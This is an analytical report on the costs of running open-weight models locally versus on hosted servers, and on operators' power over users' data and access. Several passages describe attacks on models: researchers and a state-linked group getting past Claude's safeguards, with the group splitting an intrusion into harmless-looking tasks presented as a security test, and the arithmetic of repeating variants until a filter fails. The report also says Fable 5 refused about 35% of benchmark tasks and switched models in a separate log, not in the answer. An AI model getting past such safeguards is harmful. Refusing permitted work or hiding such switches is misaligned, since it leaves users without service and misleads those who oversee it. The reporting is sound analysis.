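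Some developers already seem to be moving away from open weights. Meta, which made open weights popular with its Llama models, has not released the weights of its newer model, Muse Spark. Alibaba has offered some of its best models first, or only, through its own service. Moonshot has taken a milder step in the same direction with K3, whose terms let it take a share of what large hosts earn from the model.

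The trend is not uniform. DeepSeek has made its licence more permissive. Zvi believes, without inside information, that Alibaba's attempt at closed models failed because they were not good enough to compete with other closed models, and that the company then returned to open ones. If he is right, Alibaba releases its weights partly because its models are weaker than those of its closed competitors.

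The Chinese government could also end the supply of open-weight models. Zvi thinks that it favours openness because China is behind, and that it is prepared to clamp down hard once it considers a model too dangerous. Ball was surprised that it still permits releases as capable as K3. The supply is therefore less secure than one would expect from the number of developers, because one government has authority over most of the important ones.

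Alderson compares open weights to generic medicines, which hold down the price of older drugs and push companies to charge for new ones instead. Without open weights, he expects a handful of developers to raise prices and keep much of the value that users now enjoy. If new open-weight releases stopped, nobody could recall the models people have already downloaded, but after a year the best of them would be about eighteen months behind the frontier instead of six.

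## Running a model on shared servers or on one's own machine

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but most people rely on a company with a data centre to run it. One reason is that a chip can often serve dozens or hundreds of people at once for little more than it costs to serve one. Another is that a machine with a single user sits idle for most of the day.

### Why sharing is cheap

A language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time. For each token, the chip reads from memory every weight the model uses for that token and does about two arithmetic operations with each one. The reading takes much longer than the arithmetic. If several users are waiting for answers, the chip can process their requests as a batch, reading the weights once and using them for everybody's next token.

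Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model on one chip that uses all its weights for every token:

chip-seconds per token = the larger of pN ÷ (bB) and 2N ÷ C

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the bytes the chip can read per second, C the operations it can do per second and b the number of users in the batch. The first term is the time to read the weights, which the users share. The second is the time for the arithmetic, which the chip must do separately for each user. The chip reads and computes at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the speed.

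An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so for each token it takes 16 milliseconds to read the weights of a model with 27 billion weights at two bytes each. The arithmetic for one user takes about 0.05 milliseconds, which leaves the chip's arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. Reading and arithmetic take equally long when the number of users is b = pC ÷ 2B, where p is the bytes per weight, C is the chip's arithmetic operations per second and B is the bytes it reads per second. Here b is about 295. Up to that number, adding users barely slows the chip, and each user still gets about 60 tokens a second. With 295 users, the cost per token is about 1/300 of what a lone user would pay.

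Real servers do worse than this, mainly because the model also stores data about each conversation, which the chip has to read separately for each user. Long conversations fill the memory and keep batches small. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how a small, self-funded hosting company ran into this limit. Its first setup, with 16 of Nvidia's B200 chips, could handle only two long programming sessions at once, and trials with four and eight sessions stalled. Dividing the model differently among the same chips made room for about 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens each.

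Sharing a server also helps less with input than with output. A model can process all the tokens of a long prompt together, so even one user's long prompt keeps the chip busy.

### A small model on a gaming card

The same 27-billion-weight model takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, more than the 32 gigabytes on Nvidia's RTX 5090, the best gaming card of 2025. Quantisation shrinks the model by storing each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of values a weight can take from 65,536 to 16. To limit the loss of accuracy, the software usually divides the weights into small groups and stores a scale for each group, so that the 16 values fit the weights in it. At 4 bits, the model needs 13.5 gigabytes plus a little for the scales, which leaves more than half the card's memory for the conversation.

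Quantisation also makes the model faster, because the card has less to read. The RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 terabytes a second, so it can read 13.5 gigabytes about 130 times a second. This limits its output for one user to about 130 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read. At 16 bits, the limit would be only 33 tokens a second, even if the card had enough memory to hold the model.

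A lone user can also fill a batch. In speculative decoding, a small helper model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass through its weights, keeping those it accepts. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the vLLM project, which develops an open-source program for running models, reports that this raised K3's speed for a single user on 16 chips from 118 tokens a second to 370. The technique helps busy servers much less, because checking wrong guesses uses capacity that other customers need. When Umans tried it with eight programming sessions at once, total output fell by 27%.

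Someone who uses several AI agents at once creates a batch in the same way. Osman (2026) reports in *The Desktop Frontier* that eight older gaming cards can now run about 15 agents in parallel on a 27-billion-weight model. So a private machine's disadvantage should shrink as people give AI more long background jobs, although a few dozen requests are still far fewer than a popular service receives.

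### Kimi K3 on gaming cards

At 4 bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 44 RTX 5090 gaming cards and leave no room for conversations. At 2025 prices of just under $2,500 each, those cards would cost about $110,000, and they would draw about 25 kilowatts, as much as ten electric ovens. The actual download would need 49 cards, because it also includes the quantisation scales and stores some weights more precisely, which brings it to 1.56 terabytes. Stronger quantisation reduces the number of cards but makes each weight a cruder approximation. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most of the weights at 2.5 bits, so the model fits on a server with eight H200 chips, but it would still need at least 28 gaming cards.

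To produce any one token, though, the chips need to read only K3's 104 billion active weights, or about 52 gigabytes at 4 bits. This makes the model much faster for a lone user than its size suggests. A workstation with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory, read at half a terabyte a second, might produce nearly ten tokens a second, which is slow but usable, if the owner can afford that much memory.

But a model of this kind needs many more users before it becomes cheap to serve. If a model uses all its weights for every token, 56 users can share each reading of the weights. K3 uses only one in 56 of its experts for each token, and different tokens need different experts. If the choices were random, a batch of 56 users would need about 64% of the experts:

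1 − (1 − 1/56)^56 ≈ 0.64

The server would have to read most of the model but would use each expert it read for only about 1.6 tokens on average. By Erdil's formula, an H100 must process about 74 tokens each time it reads 4-bit weights to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. Since each K3 expert handles one token in 56, the server would need about 4,000 users generating text at the same moment to reach that number. This estimate is rough because it ignores the conversation data and the time chips spend communicating.

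Measurements of K3 also show that chips produce more tokens when users share them, but how many more depends on the workload. vLLM's developers got 111 tokens a second for one user on eight chips, or 14 per chip. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports up to 2,633 tokens a second per chip with many users, but this figure appears to include the tokens in users' prompts, which are faster to process. Umans counted only output tokens, gave every user a long new prompt and cleared the stored data between rounds. On 16 B200s, one user got 79.5 tokens a second and a full batch got 431 in total, only about five times as much.

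### Idle time and the cost of a token

A private machine also costs money while nobody is using it. Suppose an RTX 5090 costs $2,500, lasts four years, draws 0.6 kilowatts when busy and runs on electricity at $0.15 a kilowatt-hour. If it produces 130 tokens a second, the 27-billion-weight model costs:

| Use per day | Tokens per day | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 11 million | $0.34 |
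| 1 hour | 470,000 | $3.85 |
| 10 minutes | 78,000 | $22 |

These figures leave out the rest of the computer, and hosted small models are very cheap by comparison. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculated how long a $2,000 RTX 5090 would take to pay for itself in a small company. At 30 million tokens a day, it took between 4 and 292 days, depending on which hosted model it replaced. At a million tokens a day, the least favourable comparison gave 8,772 days, or 24 years, which implies a saving of only about $0.23 per million tokens. Processing 30 million tokens a day means averaging about 350 a second around the clock, which takes many simultaneous requests.

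These comparisons overstate the cost of running a model locally for people who already own suitable hardware. Someone who bought the card to play games pays only for electricity, about $0.19 per million tokens. Even for a new buyer, $2,500 over four years is only about $52 a month. Many people could afford that for a model that nobody else can watch or withdraw, though they would be paying mainly for independence, since a hosted model would be cheaper and probably better.

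The costs are much higher for K3. According to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips costs $1.013 million over five years, or about $23 an hour, including power, cooling and maintenance. The table combines this cost with vLLM's measurement of output for one user, on a similar server, and Umans's measurements for more users. It uses 176 working hours a month.

| Who uses the server | Output tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
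|---|---|---|
| One user, without a break | 111 | $57 |
| One user, two hours a day | 111 | $684 |
| 16 users, without a break | 552 | $11 |
| 16 users, working hours only | 552 | $48 |
| As many users as it can take, working hours only | 907 | $29 |

Moonshot AI charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Umans' test used about eight input tokens for every output token, so the same work on Moonshot's service would cost about $40 per million output tokens, including the input. A lone user would lose a lot of money by buying a server. An organisation with enough staff to keep the server fully used during working hours could save money, and could save a lot if it also used the server at night.

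The comparison flatters the private server in some ways. It leaves out the wages of whoever runs it, and Moonshot charges only $0.30 per million for input that its servers have recently processed. If that applied to 90% of the input, the same work would cost about $20. (A private server would also run faster in that case, so the whole comparison would shift.)

Even an organisation that makes many requests may leave a server mostly idle. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran Mixtral, an older open-weight model, on two H100s at different loads. Output cost $15.25 per million tokens at one request a second and $0.87 at 25 a second. One request a second is 86,400 a day, more than many organisations would make, yet it used only about 6% of the hardware's capacity. Patil criticises earlier break-even studies for assuming full or nearly full use.

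An organisation can avoid paying for chips that sit idle at night by renting them by the hour, but it then depends on their owner. A worldwide service has less idle time because its customers in Asia are working while those in America sleep. No law creates this advantage, so the pull towards shared servers is structural in the weaker sense that people can resist it if they pay more.

### What a single card can match

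Whether the extra cost is worth it depends on what a small model can do. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion weights, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. Epoch AI cautions that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

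Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) bases a policy argument on this finding: anything frontier models can do will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. That would seriously weaken the claim that AI concentrates power by its nature. But the argument assumes that the lag stays short, and by late November 2026 Epoch AI had published no newer estimate for consumer cards. Its 2026 figure of about four months covers open-weight models of any size, including those that need a large server.

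Some less systematic evidence comes from 2026. Osman says that Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that fits on one graphics card, beats a previous-generation model with 397 billion weights on some programming tests. The larger model still wins several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning. We would expect this if a small model can learn a skill but has less room to store facts.

Osman also predicts that by late 2027 a single 32-gigabyte card will run a model as good as GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of June 2026. Osman bases this partly on the "densing law". Researchers found that, across 51 open models, the number of weights needed for a given benchmark performance halved about every three and a half months. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, which take up 372 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. An equally good model would have to be about 16 times smaller to fit on the card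 with some memory to spare. That is four halvings, which would take 14 months at the rate the researchers found. Osman allows 18 months, which leaves room for some slowing.

Osman has a reason to be optimistic, because his company helps people run models on their own hardware, but even his forecast implies a much longer lag than Epoch AI's. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the best closed models when it came out, so on Osman's forecast a consumer card would reach that level about two years after the frontier did. Osman calls his forecast conservative, and it doesn't measure the same thing as CAISI's estimate, but together they suggest that 6 to 12 months is too short for demanding work in 2026.

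For simpler work, the lag may not matter. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), from a Stanford research group, compared frontier models with small ones that use fewer than 20 billion weights per token. The small models successfully answered 88.7% of questions that needed only one reply, although the rate varied by subject. But the test left out long tasks, where small differences in reliability add up. In the same study, data-centre chips delivered at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as local chips running the same models.

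Much everyday use could therefore move to people's own machines with little loss of quality, but most of the work that would give a company or government an advantage over its rivals could not.

### Will people bother?

Stanley (2025), in *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?*, names four developments that could favour local models: progress at the frontier could stall, small models could keep becoming more efficient, specialised models could prove more useful than general ones, and people could demand more privacy.

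Frontier models improved faster in 2026 than in 2025, and the best hosted models still have a large advantage on hard tasks. But these improvements may have already stopped mattering to someone who just wants an email rewritten. Progress can level off for one kind of task after another while it continues overall, and each time, another group of users loses a reason to pay for the newest model.

Small models have become more efficient, as Stanley hoped, which lets more people run one at home. But the same techniques make hosted models cheaper too, so running a model at home is not necessarily better value than using a hosted one. The evidence on specialisation is mixed. Qwen3.6-27B is strong at programming despite its small size, but its weaker general knowledge is a disadvantage when a job involves more than programming.

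Demand for privacy may be the strongest of the four reasons, because no improvement in hosted models removes it. It matters most to organisations with sensitive data, which can also afford the hardware.

Against all this, Stanley cites a remark by Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging service Signal, that "people don't want to run their own servers." Stanley's example is email, where anyone can set up a server and exchange messages with the whole world, but the vast majority use Gmail or one of a few other large services because that takes no expertise. Stanley thinks the ability to leave is still valuable as an escape valve. He adds that people tend to choose by brand when products differ only subtly, which would favour Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, local models might gain less than Stanley's first point suggests if frontier models stall.

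The comparison with email is a good warning, because people gave up running their own servers even though email needs very little computing. An AI model adds the cost of the hardware. But a local model is otherwise much easier to maintain than an email server. The owner of an email server must keep it online day and night, protect it from attack and prevent its messages from being marked as spam. A local model can be an ordinary program that works without an internet connection. Phone and computer makers could install one on devices before selling them, and most users would never have to think about it.

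Running a local model also achieves more than running a private email server. Someone with a private server still writes mostly to people who use Gmail, so Google gets a copy of that correspondence. A conversation with a local model involves nobody else, so one person can gain most of the benefit without persuading others to do the same.

Marlinspike's remark therefore applies best to large models that need a server and someone to maintain it. Small models may spread the way spell checkers did, as part of software people already use. That would protect people's everyday questions, but the manufacturer would probably choose the model.

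### Organisations that host their own

A company, hospital or university can run an open-weight model for its own people, a middle option between using a home computer and using a hosted frontier model. This is much more economical than home use because many people share the machine. Stanley notes that some AI companies already sell models for installation on a customer's premises, and that many firms advertise help with building such systems.

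*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimated what the hardware would cost for models of different sizes:

| Model | Hardware | Cost | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 1 RTX 5090 | $2,000 | 200 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2 A100s | $30,000 | 220 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4 A100s | $60,000 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 16 A100s | $240,000 | 800 |

Hardware cost jumps most when a model no longer fits on a gaming card. The second model in the table has about four times as many weights as the first, but its hardware costs fifteen times as much because it needs data-centre chips, which cost more per gigabyte of memory. Even so, a small law firm could afford $30,000, and most universities could afford $240,000.

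A university with 20,000 staff and students that bought one B300 server to run K3 would pay about $200,000 a year, or $10 per person. If the server ran day and night at Umans' rate for 16 simultaneous users, it could produce about 48 million output tokens a day, or 2,400 per person. That is enough for a few short answers each but far too little for everyone to run programming agents. The university could instead limit access to a few hundred people and give each of them a generous allowance.

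It would also need skilled staff. Umans found that B300s produced three times as much output per chip as B200s at the same load but cost only about 1.4 times as much to rent. A university that had bought B200s a year earlier would be left with the less cost-effective chips. For reliable service, Umans recommends four servers of eight B300s each, and more if customers can't tolerate an outage.

None of these studies counts how many organisations host their own models. Sales figures for hosted models exclude private servers, and download counts don't show whether anyone used the files. Self-hosting is established enough to support suppliers, but this evidence gives no good basis for saying whether it accounts for 2% of AI use or 20%.

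Organisations that don't want to run a server can use an independent host, which doesn't need to be enormous to get the savings from sharing. Suppose K3 needs 4,000 people generating text at once to run at its cheapest, as in the rough estimate above. If the average customer generates text for 15 minutes a day, and use is spread evenly around the clock, about one in a hundred customers is active at any moment, so the host would need some 400,000 customers. A billion users would be enough for 2,500 hosts of that size. A larger host would still get better prices for chips and could cope more easily with sudden demand, but it would spend no less per user on reading the weights.

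Umans had K3 running on the day Moonshot released the weights, without advance access or a partnership, and opened it to all customers within a week. Batching therefore explains why people share servers, but not why most of them use the servers of a few companies. A small company can start hosting an open-weight model quickly if it can get the chips, but only the developer and the hosts it chooses can offer a closed model.

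## What the operator of a hosted model can see and do

A small host like Umans can record its users' text, alter the model or refuse service as easily as OpenAI can, but OpenAI can do these things to the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. The large operators promise to restrain themselves, but some of these promises would be much easier to break than others.

### The path of a message

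Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether a lump in the neck is serious.

1. The phone encrypts the message before sending it. The internet provider can tell that the phone is talking to OpenAI but can't read the question.
2. A server decrypts the message. It may belong to yet another company. For business customers who choose an American or European address, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to keep decryption inside the region.
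3. The service adds the system prompt, the earlier conversation and any stored memories, and the model computes its answer. On an ordinary server, all of this sits in the chip's memory in readable form while the model works.
4. Classifiers, which are smaller automated models, check the question and often the answer for signs of misuse. They can block a request, pass it to a weaker model or flag the account.
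5. The service stores the conversation. OpenAI (2026) encrypts the stored copy, which would defeat a thief who took the disk. It does not keep out a company that holds the keys.
6. The service may also save a note, such as that the user is worried about a lump, and use it in later conversations.

OpenAI lets a limited number of staff and outside contractors open conversations from personal accounts for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It logs each access and advises people not to enter anything sensitive that they "would not want reviewed or used". Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), an employer's administrators can also read conversations on a workplace account.

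The periods in the table come from the two companies' own terms, including Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, and an OpenAI guide to workplace accounts. An API is the connection through which a customer's software uses a model.

| Service | How long the operator keeps the text | Does it train on the text? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | yes, unless the user opts out |
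| ChatGPT, temporary chat | up to 30 days | no |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | until the user deletes it, or for a period the employer sets (at least 90 days) | not by default |
| OpenAI's API | up to 30 days in monitoring logs, longer for some features | only if the customer opts in |
| OpenAI's API with zero data retention | not kept after processing, with some exceptions | only if the customer opts in |
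| Claude, personal account | until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | only if the user allows it |
| Claude's strongest models, business use | 30 days as a rule | only with explicit permission |

The exceptions allow much longer storage. If a user lets Anthropic train on personal chats, the company may keep them for up to five years with identifying details removed. It keeps conversations for up to two years if its systems flag them as breaking the rules, and keeps the safety scores for up to seven. Both companies keep text for longer when the law requires it.

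### What the whole stream reveals

An operator can learn about one person from a single conversation. Operators have also published studies of what they can learn from all their users' conversations combined.

In December 2024 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system for finding out what people do with Claude without having staff read their chats:

1. A Claude model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other private details.
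2. Another program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
3. Claude writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups that contain too few people.
4. Claude arranges the groups under broader headings, which staff can browse.

Tamkin's team ran Clio on a million conversations from free and paid personal accounts. Over 10% were about web and mobile programming, more than 7% about education and nearly 6% about business strategy. When the team tested Clio on invented conversations whose topics the team already knew, it identified the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

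Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, an operator could have a model read a billion conversations for about $500,000. A censor who opens letters is limited by the number of people available to read them, but using a model largely removes that limit.

Anthropic can also trace a pattern back to the accounts behind it. It used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, the overall pattern did, and the company removed the accounts.

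*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), an OpenAI study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, used about 1.1 million messages from personal accounts. The researchers took one message from each of a random sample of conversations between May 2024 and June 2025, leaving out users who had opted out of training. Software removed personal details, and models sorted the messages by topic, so nobody on the team read them. By July 2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's adults, who sent about 2.5 billion messages a day. The share of messages unrelated to paid work had risen from 53% to 73% in a year.

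Practical advice, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, and programming for only 4.2%. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9%, or nearly 50 million messages a day. The team also matched conversations from about 130,000 users with outside records of education and occupation, inside a secure system that released results only for groups of at least 100 people.

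Both teams took care to protect individuals. But only the operator can do this kind of research, and it decides what to publish. For example, a health ministry that wanted to know what people were asking ChatGPT about a new illness would have to ask OpenAI.

### A dispute over unpublished research

An operator's ability to see what its users share can cause distrust even if it never misuses what it sees. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported this in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*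 (2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). That may well be true, since two groups looking through similar data can find the same thing. But Anthropic's consumer terms allow it to train on chats when the user agrees, so a general assurance is weaker evidence than the records of the Copenhagen team's conversations would be. Anthropic holds those records, so the scientists can't check its answer, and the company would find it hard to clear itself without letting an outsider examine them.

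### Who else can reach the chats

Courts can also order an operator to keep stored conversations or hand them over. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's output, including conversations that users had deleted, because it might contain evidence. OpenAI fought the order and promised that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the data. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

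The users were not parties to the lawsuit, but OpenAI had to preserve their text even if they pressed "delete". Business customers with zero data retention were unaffected, because OpenAI did not keep their text and so had nothing to preserve or hand over to a court.

Police can obtain conversations with a warrant, and operators sometimes contact the police without being asked. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers examine chats in which someone appears to be planning to hurt others, and that it may report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. Its privacy policy is broader and lets it share data with authorities if it determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law.

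In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a person who went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. Employees discussed telling the Canadian police, but the company decided the chats did not show a credible and imminent threat. After the killings, it relaxed its criteria for reporting. Many people who would object to a company reading their chats also blamed OpenAI for not acting on what it had read, and it's hard to see how an operator could satisfy both demands.

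Conversations can also pass to a new owner, and users have little say over who that is. Character.AI, a companion service whose users confide in invented characters, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says user data will move with the service, except the accounts and data of people under 18. OpenAI's policy likewise allows it to transfer personal data to a successor in a bankruptcy or merger.

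### Banning customers and weakening answers

An operator's simplest sanction is to close an account, which it mostly does to spammers, fraudsters and hackers but can also do to competitors. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it sold to Windsurf, a maker of programming software, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Two months later Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude because OpenAI had broken its terms.

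A customer who loses an account knows about it, but when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it planned to weaken some answers without telling the people who received them. In the model's 319-page system card, which describes its safety and abilities, the company announced new measures against people trying to build their own frontier language models. According to the original text, quoted in Willison (2026), these measures "will not be visible to the user".

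For cybersecurity and biology, Fable 5 handed suspicious requests to a weaker model and told the user. For frontier AI development, it would keep answering, but less well. The system card named three methods:

- Prompt modification: the service changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors: the service adds chosen numbers to the model's internal calculations and so pushes its behaviour in one direction.
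- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning: the service switches on a small set of extra trained weights.

Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It reasoned that its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing the rule this way would avoid helping the people most willing to break it.

Researchers were furious, including some who usually side with Anthropic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. This objection matters most for the concentration of power, because an operator with the best model could use its servers to slow down anyone trying to catch up.

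Anthropic backed down within about a day. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the new arrangement under June 11. In Claude's apps, Anthropic now sends flagged requests to the latest Opus model and notifies the user. Through the API, it blocks the request and gives a reason, unless the customer has asked to switch to another model. The restriction remains, though Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it.

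The company announced the policy itself, which a company bent on deceiving its users would not have done. But people learned of it from a document, and they would have struggled to learn of it from the answers. Suppose a model normally succeeds at 70% of a researcher's tasks and the operator cuts this to 60%. To detect the change reliably, the researcher would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 350

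comparable tasks on each version. (The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real decline.) The researcher would also need access to the unweakened version, which only the operator could provide.

Ordinary changes cause the same uncertainty. In April 2026, programmers complained that Claude had become worse. An Anthropic executive said the company had lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, because users thought it used too many tokens. Fortune (2026) reported that many users had missed the announcement and that some suspected Anthropic was short of compute. Anthropic denied degrading its models to cope with demand, but users could not check whether this was true.

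Even a disclosed switch to a weaker model is easy to miss. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log, not in the answer.

### The order of June 12

Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government directive. In a letter to Amodei, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, would fall under export controls, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. The controls covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

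Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a minor flaw and had not given details of its concern. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

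The concern turned out to involve a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify weaknesses in some software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same weaknesses. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from these results, but anyone with access to the other models could repeat the tests.

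The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the change on X. Anthropic restored access on July 1. By then it had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to future models and a share of its compute.

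The order was meant for foreigners but cut off everyone, because an operator can shut down a whole model much more easily than it can separate customers by nationality. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order also removed little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. A government can forbid companies in its territory to host an open-weight model, but it can't switch off the copies on other people's machines.

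### Stored memory and the cost of leaving

Users who dislike how an operator behaves can switch to another, but the assistant's memory of them makes switching harder. ChatGPT began saving details about its users in 2024 and drawing on all their past conversations in 2025. The service stores notes and old chats and puts the pieces that seem relevant into the prompt, without changing the model's weights. After a year, it may have details of a user's job, family, illnesses and preferred way of writing an email that a new assistant would lack.

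Because the memory is text, users could easily move it to another chatbot. OpenAI lets people export their chat history. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that gives new users a prompt to paste into their old chatbot. The old chatbot then writes out what it has stored, and the user pastes that into Claude. Having a model read a complete history is also cheap. Someone whose chats total 10,000 tokens a day has 3.65 million tokens after a year. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens for Kimi K3, so having it read them all would cost about $11.

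Lock-in through an assistant's memory is mostly a business decision, like a phone company's refusal to let customers keep their numbers. Lock-in is more serious when the assistant also has permission to use someone's email, calendar and files, or when a company has built its routines around one model's agents, because an export file doesn't include those permissions or routines.

### What monitoring catches

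Operators have a good reason to watch their customers. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it judged to be working for the Chinese state was using Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations around the world. The hackers had divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was helping with a security test. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the victims. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no operator would have seen what they were doing.

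Some attacks are invisible to an operator that forgets each request at once. In one of them, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If a safeguard stops 99.5% of the attempts, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92%

A single failed attempt to misuse a model looks unimportant. An operator that stores requests can see when one account has made 500 such attempts, and can close the account. Anthropic gives this as one reason it keeps text sent to its strongest models for 30 days.

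### Contracts against keeping data

Businesses with sensitive information have long bought zero data retention, under which the operator processes a request and then discards it. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises that staff cannot read these customers' text. It still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child abuse, because the law requires it to report them. Customers need OpenAI's approval, and the terms let OpenAI withdraw the option for a particular customer and model with written notice.

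An operator can easily change its data retention terms, as Anthropic did in June. When it released Fable 5, it began requiring businesses that wanted its strongest models to accept 30 days of retention, even if they had previously bought zero data retention. This was difficult for many banks, hospitals and law firms, which still had their own duties of confidentiality. On August 19 OpenAI said it planned to keep offering zero retention for its best models. Anthropic backed down in September after pushback (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*).

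The companies' new systems are meant to detect patterns of misuse without the companies collecting the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can store recent conversations in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans them for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen passwords, and sends any warning to the customer's staff. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the cloud company charges for the storage. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also sends OpenAI a short signal with the type and severity of the suspected misuse.

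These systems weaken the argument that catching criminals requires the operator to keep everyone's conversations, but the operator still decides what counts as suspicious. Software that can report a cyberattack without revealing the text could report a union organiser in the same way, and the customer would have to rely on the operator's description of what the software looks for.

Customers with more bargaining power have more influence over the operator. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. People with personal accounts were not consulted in the same way. OpenAI has promised features that would keep personal chats private even from its employees, except when automated systems detect a serious danger.

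A more basic weakness of a contract is that the text still passes through the operator's servers in readable form. If the operator keeps a copy, the customer can sue only if they find out.

### Hardware that hides the text

Confidential computing replaces part of that trust with a technical check. The model runs in a sealed section of a chip, whose memory the chip encrypts so that other software on the machine, including the operator's, cannot read it. The user's device then proceeds as follows:

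1. The chip computes a hash of the software in the sealed section. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the code.
2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an attestation.
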